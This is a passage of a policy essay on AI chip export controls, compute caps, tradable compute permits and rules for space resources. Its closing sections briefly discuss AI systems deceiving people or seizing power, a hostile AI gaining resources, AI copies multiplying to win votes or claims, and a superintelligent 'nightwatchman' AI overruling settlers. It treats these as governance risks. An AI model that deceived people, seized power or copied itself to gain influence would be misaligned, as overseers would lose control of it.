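The quotas never took effect. Two days before companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Exporters still had to meet an older requirement. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026), they needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country, wherever that company operated.

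In January 2026 the United States relaxed its limits on chip exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security now considers licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Exports of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and the exporter must show that the exports won't delay any American buyer's order. The quota stops growing once American customers move on to a newer chip.

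In the meantime, Chinese companies could rent chips from data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises it. This rule and the earlier ones leave the following controls in place.

| Buyer | What applies in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buyers in China and Macau | Case-by-case licences for H200-class chips. Officials presume they will refuse anything better |
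| Companies with headquarters in an arms-embargoed country, wherever they operate | A licence, which officials presume they will refuse |
| Data centres that supply "significant" compute to such companies | A licence |
| Buyers in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | A licence, unless the buyer's headquarters are in the United States |

The United States chose those five countries because it thinks chips are unusually likely to leak from them. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) refers to reports that a company called Megaspeed made deals for $12 billion of Nvidia's chips, some of which may have gone to China. Seabed mining companies found small states to sponsor them, and chip buyers have a similar incentive to use a company in a third country.

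A licence from one government is also of little use if another government objects. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each could buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Then Beijing, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology, held back its own approval for large imports. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping them to China.

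With a published quota, a country at least knew what to expect, whereas licences depend on officials' judgement and on who is pressing them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the bureau pressured staff to approve H200 sales faster. According to the bureau's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. Other governments have no vote on these rules, just as they have none when the FCC licenses satellites.

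### A ceiling on training

Other proposals would limit how chips may be used, whoever owns them. The draft treaty in Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that a chip performs. It would require states to regulate any AI system that took more than 10^21 FLOP to develop, and to ban any that took more than 10^24.

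The ban would cover possession and use as well as development. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, twenty times the limit, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw it.

This is a moratorium, like the ban on mining in Antarctica. It would be much harder to agree on, because AI companies would immediately lose money. A long ban also raises the reward for leaving the treaty, as the seabed calculation showed.

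The limit would apply to each system separately, so a company could train any number of systems just below it. A fishing treaty would have the same gap if it limited the size of ships but not the catch.

CCAMLR's members have never agreed to change the trigger level for krill fishing, but it still allows the same catch. A fixed compute cap would get looser every year, because better algorithms do more with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, then after three years a developer could stay under a cap of 10^25 FLOP and train a system that would originally have taken 27 times as much. A treaty that needs consensus to change its cap would therefore favour members that want faster AI development, since any one of them could block a lower cap.

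Miotti's draft provides for a yearly review and for a future agency that could adjust the thresholds itself. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a panel of experts that would lower the cap whenever a model matched an earlier one's performance with less compute. They note that the European Commission can already update the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval. These remedies are sensible, but a state would have to let officials tighten its obligations without its consent, which most of the big fishing nations would refuse to do for krill.

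### Tradable permits, worked for two firms

A regulator could limit the total compute that companies use the way carbon markets limit emissions, by issuing permits for a fixed amount and letting companies trade them.

Suppose one permit lets a company run 10,000 AI chips for a year, and the regulator issues 100. Firm A's first permit is worth $100 million to it, and each further permit is worth $1 million less than the one before. Firm B's first permit is worth $60 million to it, and the value of further permits falls at the same rate. Each firm gets 50 permits free.

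At that point another permit is worth about $50 million to A, and B would lose about $10 million by giving one up. They trade until an extra permit is worth the same to both, $30 million, when A has 70 permits and B has 30. A pays B $600 million for the 20 permits, which are worth $800 million to A and $400 million to B, so each firm gains $200 million.

If the regulator auctioned the permits at a single price instead, A would again take 70 and B 30, at $30 million each, and the public would receive $3 billion.

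| | Firm A keeps | Firm B keeps | The public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free permits, no trading | $3.75 billion | $1.75 billion | Nothing |
| Free permits, then trading | $3.95 billion | $1.95 billion | Nothing |
| Auction | $2.45 billion | $0.45 billion | $3 billion |

As Coase predicted for radio frequencies, the first allocation decides only who gets the money. Free permits based on past use would in effect be given out first come, first served, with $3 billion going to the earliest users.

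The regulator also has to get the cap right. A wants at most 100 permits and B at most 60, so issuing 160 would push the price to zero and limit nothing. The European Union's regulators made this mistake after their carbon market opened in 2005. They later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 per cent, according to Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*.

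Carbon markets offer less guidance on cases where one firm wants to shut out another. Suppose that A would earn an extra $1 billion a year if B had no compute at all. B's 30 permits are worth $1.35 billion to B and only $450 million to A for its own use. The extra profit from shutting B out raises their value to A to $1.45 billion, so A would outbid B for all of them. A permit scheme therefore needs a limit on how much one firm may hold.

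Christoph would also weight permits by risk. An independent evaluator would give each developer a multiplier, so that a developer with weak safeguards would need more permits for the same compute. If B used 30 units of compute and improved its safeguards enough to cut its multiplier from 1.5 to 1, it would need 15 fewer permits and save $450 million at the old price. Savings that large would give developers a strong incentive to improve safety, but also to pressure the evaluator. The small-business discounts in American spectrum auctions created a similar temptation.

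The proposals differ in what a permit would cover. Christoph's covers large training runs, which companies might split up to stay under the threshold. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would cap the compute that companies use to run models for consumers, but not the compute they use for training. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, would cap chip and robot production. In its 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China also agree to pause frontier research temporarily, according to Semafor.

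Permits to build are the easiest to enforce because so few factories make AI chips. Consumer chips could become a gap. The scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* suggests that governments might have to require permits for consumer chips too, or redesign them so that nobody could use them for training, if their production looked likely to reach about twice its present level.

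Under Plan A, production could still quadruple every year, and the American cap for 2032 would be 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots. A robot permit would cost around $200,000, so 80 million would raise $16 trillion, about half of what the American economy produces in a year. The government would pay the proceeds from all the permits to its citizens as a dividend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that the dividend spreads the income but leaves the chips and robots with a few owners. It adds that permits would be harder to evade than a tax, since companies would have to buy them before building anything. A LessWrong commentary, *Plan A by AI 2040*, calls setting the caps the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. The caps fix each country's future share of industry, and no way of dividing them is obviously fair.

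### Belfield's inspectors and chip suppliers

Belfield proposes two institutions that depend on each other. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for the most powerful models, check that states and companies followed them, and help other countries share the benefits. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that make advanced chips would refuse to export large quantities to any state the agency had not found compliant. A state that later complied could start buying again.

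The model for governing computing power is nuclear regulation. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects reactors, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars its members from exporting nuclear material to states that don't accept the inspections.

Belfield would build the system in stages, starting with a registry that follows each advanced chip from the factory to the scrapyard. Reports from Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin. Random audits would then check for missing chips, and whoever last held a missing chip would be responsible for it. Later chips could also let inspectors verify their approximate location. An inspector would send a chip a coded message and time the reply, which would arrive late if the chip were further away than its owner said. The final stage would be to withhold chips from states outside the system.

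Of the four regimes, the International Seabed Authority is the most similar to Belfield's agency, since it also grants licences on condition that a state takes responsibility for its companies. Belfield's agency would have a better sanction, because a country that wants to stay near the frontier of AI has to keep buying new chips, whereas the United States needs nothing from the seabed authority and can ignore it.

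But the seabed authority also shows what happens when a major power stays out. Belfield thought in 2024 that the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. The main reply to the charge that this was hostile to China was that existing controls cut it off completely, while the new agreement would offer it a way back. That reply is weaker now that the United States has licensed H200s for China without asking to inspect what Chinese companies train on them, and China has turned many of them away. James reports that Chinese-made chips now dominate the Chinese market. They may be less advanced than Nvidia's best, but China loses less by staying outside the agreement as it makes more of its own chips.

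Belfield accepts that critics could see the agreement as unfairly dividing states that are allowed a dangerous technology from states that are not, an old complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. A handful of chip-making countries would set conditions for everybody else, much as the consultative parties do in Antarctica, but newcomers could not earn a vote by doing research, as they can there. Inspections would also take time to arrange. The International Atomic Energy Agency agreed its model inspection rules thirteen years after its founding.

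### Compute for countries that have none

Governments already pool some public compute. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the American National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC as examples. Both give researchers time on machines they could not afford, but mainly serve researchers in their own country or region.

Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, who headed the 2025 AI summit in Paris, called before it for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. A gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, so €500 million would build about 10 megawatts. A 1 per cent levy on $500 billion of annual data-centre spending would raise $5 billion a year, enough for 80 to 100 megawatts. That $5 billion is about seven times the royalties that six seabed mines might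 pay in their best years.

A scheme like this is a reserved share, like the ITU's reserved orbital positions and the seabed authority's Enterprise. Those have both achieved little for lack of money, but a country could use its share of compute without first building anything, because a researcher in Malawi can use a computer in Norway. If the country didn't need all its hours one month, the operator could sell the rest and pay the country, much as Tonga leased out its orbital slots.

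Computing time on a machine abroad doesn't give a government jurisdiction over that machine, though. Lehdonvirta and colleagues observe that a government needs some of the hardware on its own territory to enforce its own rules on AI. Hosting hardware costs far more than computing time.

### The case against a commons

Garrido-Merchán uses Elinor Ostrom's work to treat compute as a kind of commons. But Ostrom's theory is about shared resources that are hard to keep people from using, and a chip's owner can easily exclude others.

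A stronger objection is that chips, unlike seabed nodules, exist only if somebody pays to make them. Suppose a company is deciding whether to spend $50 billion on a gigawatt data centre that it expects to bring in $60 billion. If an international body took a fifth of the capacity for other countries without paying, the company would expect only $48 billion and wouldn't build, so the other countries would get no capacity.

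If the company expected $100 billion, it would still build, and the other countries would get their share. The objection therefore applies more to large or unpredictable claims than to small ones that companies know about in advance. A claim on existing data centres would not remove their chips, but it would discourage anyone thinking of building another. People who want a cap because they think AI is dangerous want the rule to deter construction, but a rule that does that can't also supply poorer countries with compute.

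Ostrom's own examples avoid much of this problem because they were irrigation systems and fisheries with a definite membership, not resources open to the whole world. The members contributed to the upkeep and made the rules. A group of universities or small states that paid for a cluster together would fit that description and take nothing from anyone.

Limits on chips may also protect whoever is already ahead. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and makes another 100 next year. A newcomer that buys a fifth of the new chips will have a tenth of the total. If a treaty stops production, the newcomer can get chips only from those who have them, and the shares stay near the 75 per cent and 15 per cent that Pilz and colleagues found for the United States and China. Free permits based on past use would also protect those already ahead.

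A ceiling on training holds back the leaders first and lets others catch up to the same limit, but this effect depends on what happens to models already over the limit. Miotti's draft would ban them. A treaty that stopped only new training would leave the leading companies with models that nobody else could lawfully match.

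## Whether to write the rules before the resource is valuable

A treaty limiting AI chips would take something away from companies that already own them. Hardly anyone uses resources beyond Earth's orbit yet, so governments could agree on rules for them while few have much to lose. How urgent these rules are depends on whether those resources could become valuable faster than governments can negotiate.

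### The argument for agreeing early

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), of Forethought, a research group that studies how rapid AI progress might change the world, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that resources in space could soon become valuable. They expect AI systems to do much of the work of research and fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Robots would then build factories that make more robots, and companies would soon want ore from the rest of the solar system, as well as sunlight, since Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output.

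Their historical comparison is Russia, which grew from a regional power in the mid-1500s to an empire fifty times larger by 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. Modern Russia still draws much of its power from that land. A country that expanded into space first could gain a similar advantage without fighting anyone.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against waiting for a superintelligent AI to draft the rules. Treaties take years to negotiate however good the advice is, and the chance of a fair bargain disappears once one country is ahead, because the leader would have no reason to offer the other anything. At present neither the United States nor China knows which of them will lead. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of an enormous resource to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, because a fifth would already be more than it could easily use.

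They also argue that early decisions on small matters set precedents. Governments may soon settle who owns what a company mines from an asteroid, and they could later apply the same rule to much larger claims. The record supports this, but the precedents so far favour whoever comes first. NASA bought lunar soil to establish that companies can sell it, and the FCC licensed a million satellites without comparing rival plans for the same orbits.

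*Space governance*, a guide by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that the most distant questions may be the easiest to settle. Any one state is less likely than humanity to survive for thousands of years, so a government has little stake in who owns other star systems and might make concessions to look cooperative. The guide adds that this may not hold in practice. It didn't in 1979, when American campaigners fought hard to keep their country out of the Moon Agreement even though lunar mining was decades away.

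### What a head start is worth

Suppose two countries each send an identical robot factory to the asteroid belt, and each factory can build copies of itself. Industry in space doubles every *d* months, and the first country starts *L* months before the second. When the second country has been growing for *t* months, its industry is 2^(t/d) times its original size, and the first country's is 2^((t+L)/d) times its original size. The ratio between them is 2^(L/d), which doesn't depend on *t*, so the first country stays ahead by the same factor for as long as both keep growing.

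| Industry doubles every | Three-month lead | One-year lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 8 times | 4,096 times | 16.8 million times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 16 times | 256 times |
| Year | 1.2 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 5 years | 1.04 times | 1.15 times | 1.3 times |

The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms. A 1,000-tonne factory would need about 51 doublings to turn all of it into machinery, which would take a little over four years at one doubling a month and 51 years at one a year. If two countries started with factories of the same size and grew at the same rate until the ore ran out, the one that started a year late would get about 0.02 per cent of it at one doubling a month and a third at one a year. Starting with a factory ten times larger would save only about three doublings.

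The doubling time therefore matters most, and nobody knows what it would be. The world economy now takes more than twenty years to double. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total research labour AI can do is growing more than twentyfold a year, doubling in under three months. But that growth comes from better software and more chips, while a factory on an asteroid has to dig, smelt and get rid of its heat.

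The calculation also assumes that the follower never learns to grow faster than the leader. If its doubling time were a sixth shorter, it would catch up after five times the original lead, or five years for a one-year lead. Most of the ore would still be there with yearly doubling, but with monthly doubling the leader would have used it all by then. Accelerating growth would be worse for the follower. In a toy example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, the leader's economy goes from 20 to about 150 times the size of the follower's in one unit of time.

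Finally, the leader has to be able to keep what it mines. American law already lets companies own the ore they extract, and seventy countries have accepted that extraction is not in itself appropriation. A leader could therefore take nearly the whole belt without claiming sovereignty over any of it. A limit on how much one miner may take would restrain the leader far more than the ban on claiming sovereignty does.

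The contest might also end on Earth before it reaches space. The sunlight reaching Earth carries roughly 9,000 times as much energy as people use, so energy use could double about thirteen times before matching it. Heat would probably stop growth sooner, since MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as Earth receives from the sun would warm the planet by about 25°C. At one doubling a month, a country with a year's lead would have completed most of those doublings before its rival began, and there would be nobody left to bargain with over space. At one doubling a year, a year's lead would matter little and there would be plenty of time to negotiate. Early rules for space probably matter most when growth falls between these two rates, or when one country leads in industry on Earth and another in launching rockets.

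### Control of the way up

SpaceX launched more than 80 per cent of the mass that reached orbit in 2025, according to Pethokoukis (2026) in *SpaceX and the Economics of Space*. In an episode summarised in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why its Starship rocket could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity. To reach that share, American launches would have to carry about 25 times as much mass as in 2025 if other countries launched no more than they do now, and about 50 times as much if other countries doubled their launches.

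They also discuss whether the United States could use such a lead to keep rivals out of space. It would do this with the space-based interceptors planned for Golden Dome, President Trump's missile-defence programme. These satellites are designed to ram a ballistic missile while its engines are still burning, and a rocket carrying a rival's satellites is a similar target. Parrack expects the United States to build this capability but refrain from using it.

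In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) call space-based interceptors the Golden Dome programme's most contentious element, and model how many the United States would need against different adversaries. Rivals could jam or hack the satellites, use lasers against them from the ground, or attack American launch sites. Filling orbits with debris would be a weak way to shut others out of space. According to Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, rocket builders could add shielding, which would add a large but manageable amount of weight.

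A lead can alarm rivals even if the leader doesn't use it to exclude them. The Space Review describes leaked documents in which Russian and Chinese partners planned weapons against Starlink, and one Chinese presentation called the constellation a "space blockade". A real blockade would break Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, which promises every state free access. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a clear rule is useful even without a police force, because other countries are more likely to act against an obvious violation while they still can.

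### Settlements too far away to police

MacAskill and Moorhouse would require a high degree of international consensus before anyone launches a mission beyond the solar system. Sending such missions might not take long, since they calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. They also think a settled star system would be easier to defend than to attack, so whoever arrived first might keep it indefinitely.

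No existing regime could govern such a settlement. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires a state to supervise its companies continually, but an order would take more than four years to reach even the nearest star. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that each probe carry a superintelligent AI strong enough to overrule the settlers and enforce a short code. The code would bar settlers from seizing other people's property, doing anything that might destroy the universe, or creating suffering on a vast scale. The AI would also stop any further probe from leaving without a copy of the AI aboard. Otherwise, the settlers would govern themselves.

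Forethought recognises that this could lock in a bad code for a very long time, and that a bug in identical nightwatchmen would appear in every settlement at once. Using different designs avoids the shared bug but makes it more likely that some design is faulty. If each design had an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the chance of at least one flawed design would be about 10 per cent with ten designs and 63 per cent with a hundred. Variety is still safer against harm that stays in one star system, but not against harm that spreads everywhere from a single failure. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the narrow code. Delaying launches while people work this out would have very little downside now, because nobody can build the probes.

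### How early rules have fared

| Rule | What people were doing when states adopted it | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | A few governments were launching satellites | Still in force, but allocates nothing |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Nobody was mining | The leading space powers stayed out |
| Seabed rules, 1982 | Nobody was mining, but many expected to soon | States rewrote them in 1994, and there are still no commercial mines |
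| Krill trigger level, early 1990s | Fleets were fishing well below it | The fleet first reached it in 2025 and had to stop |
| Antarctic mining ban, 1991 | Nobody was mining | Has held |
| ITU satellite milestones, 2019 | States had already filed for very large constellations | Apply only in some bands, and the ITU's board has granted extensions |

The Antarctic ban and the seabed rules both came before any mining, but only the seabed rules depended on a forecast. A ban works the same way whether the ore is worth a little or a lot. The seabed negotiators had to guess when mining would start and how much metal it would produce. In his 1967 speech, Arvid Pardo estimated that an international agency could be earning about $6 billion a year by 1975. No mines opened, so the industrial countries could stay out of the treaty until they got better terms without losing any income.

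The parts of the seabed regime that did not depend on a forecast have outlasted the nickel limit. They include the ban on ownership, the need for a licence and the reservation of half of each nodule site, a share that stays the same whatever the price. An early agreement on space should therefore be safer if it settles who decides, what is forbidden and what proportion goes to others, but does not set fixed quantities.

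The Antarctic mining ban is weak evidence for MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, because nobody has yet wanted the ore enough to test it. The krill limit is better evidence, because members agreed on it when it constrained nobody, and it held when the fleet's catch reached it, partly because raising it needs consensus. But krill fishing grew over decades, and no early rule in the table has faced a resource that became valuable within a year or two. Riordan and colleagues also found that only a minority of legal and policy scholars supported an Antarctic-style freeze on claims in space.

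### Temporary rules and rules with a trigger

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several possible restrictions on resources in space, from a complete ban on owning or using them to a requirement for UN approval. The rules could be temporary, and they could take effect only after a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy growing to 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. A government that expects the trigger never to occur gives up very little by signing.

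The outcome of a temporary rule depends on what happens when it expires. If a temporary ban on asteroid mining lapsed as the krill zone rule did, mining would return to first come, first served, and the countries best placed to mine would have a strong reason to let the talks fail. If the ban instead continued until states agreed on a replacement, failed talks would favor those who never wanted mining.

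A trigger has to come early enough. 80,000 Hours puts the private space industry at just over $300 billion a year and government space budgets at about $70 billion, together roughly 0.3 per cent of the world economy. The space economy would reach the 1 per cent threshold in fewer than two doublings and the size of today's world economy in fewer than seven more. At one doubling a month, growing from the threshold to that size would take about seven months. States took most of fifteen years to negotiate UNCLOS, so the trigger would have to activate rules already written and ratified. The Moon Agreement's trigger only obliges its parties to start negotiating, and the agreement names nobody to decide when mining is close enough.

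If the rules took effect when the space industry reached a certain size, a boom in satellite broadband could trigger rules about asteroids, because most of the industry now sells services to people on Earth. Launch costs would give an earlier warning. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* puts today's cost at roughly $1,500 a kilogram, and estimates that solar power in orbit would match the cost of off-grid power on Earth at about $250 and undercut every current source on Earth at around $50. But launch companies have no duty to publish their costs. Mass launched to orbit is easier for governments to check, because they track the rockets and satellites themselves.

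Even a clear trigger can fail if members dislike the result, as the seabed's two-year rule did in 2023.

### AI systems as claimants

*Space AI* (2025), a survey of the uses of AI in space, asks which laws would govern an AI operating on the Moon. If somebody owns the AI, the answer is fairly clear. The state that registered the spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it, and that state's law determines who owns what the AI digs up.

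An AI would need a state to act for it to get a claim of its own. The ITU accepts filings only from governments. The seabed regime accepts applications from states, state enterprises, and people or companies that are nationals of a member state or controlled by one or its nationals. The Outer Space Treaty allows "non-governmental entities" to operate with a state's authorisation and supervision, but doesn't define the term. If one country gave AI systems legal personality, an AI could apply for a space licence there, and that country would be internationally responsible for what the AI did.

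An AI might not need legal personality, because it could make every decision for a company that people own on paper. The International Seabed Authority has mostly judged who controls an applicant by where the company is registered, and an AI has no nationality to trace.

MacAskill and Moorhouse see a case for letting AI systems own property and make contracts. An AI with a lawful way to get what it wants has less reason to deceive people or seize power. But the same rights would give a hostile AI more resources to start from, so MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend researching which rights to grant before anyone grants them.

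They also point out that giving each running copy of an AI a vote would hand power to whichever system copied itself fastest. A rule that gave each applicant one site would have the same problem, since an AI with a thousand copies could apply a thousand times. A limit on each sponsoring state, like the one for seabed nodules, would work better, because an AI cannot copy a state. But it could still seek sponsorship from several states, as The Metals Company did with Nauru and Tonga.
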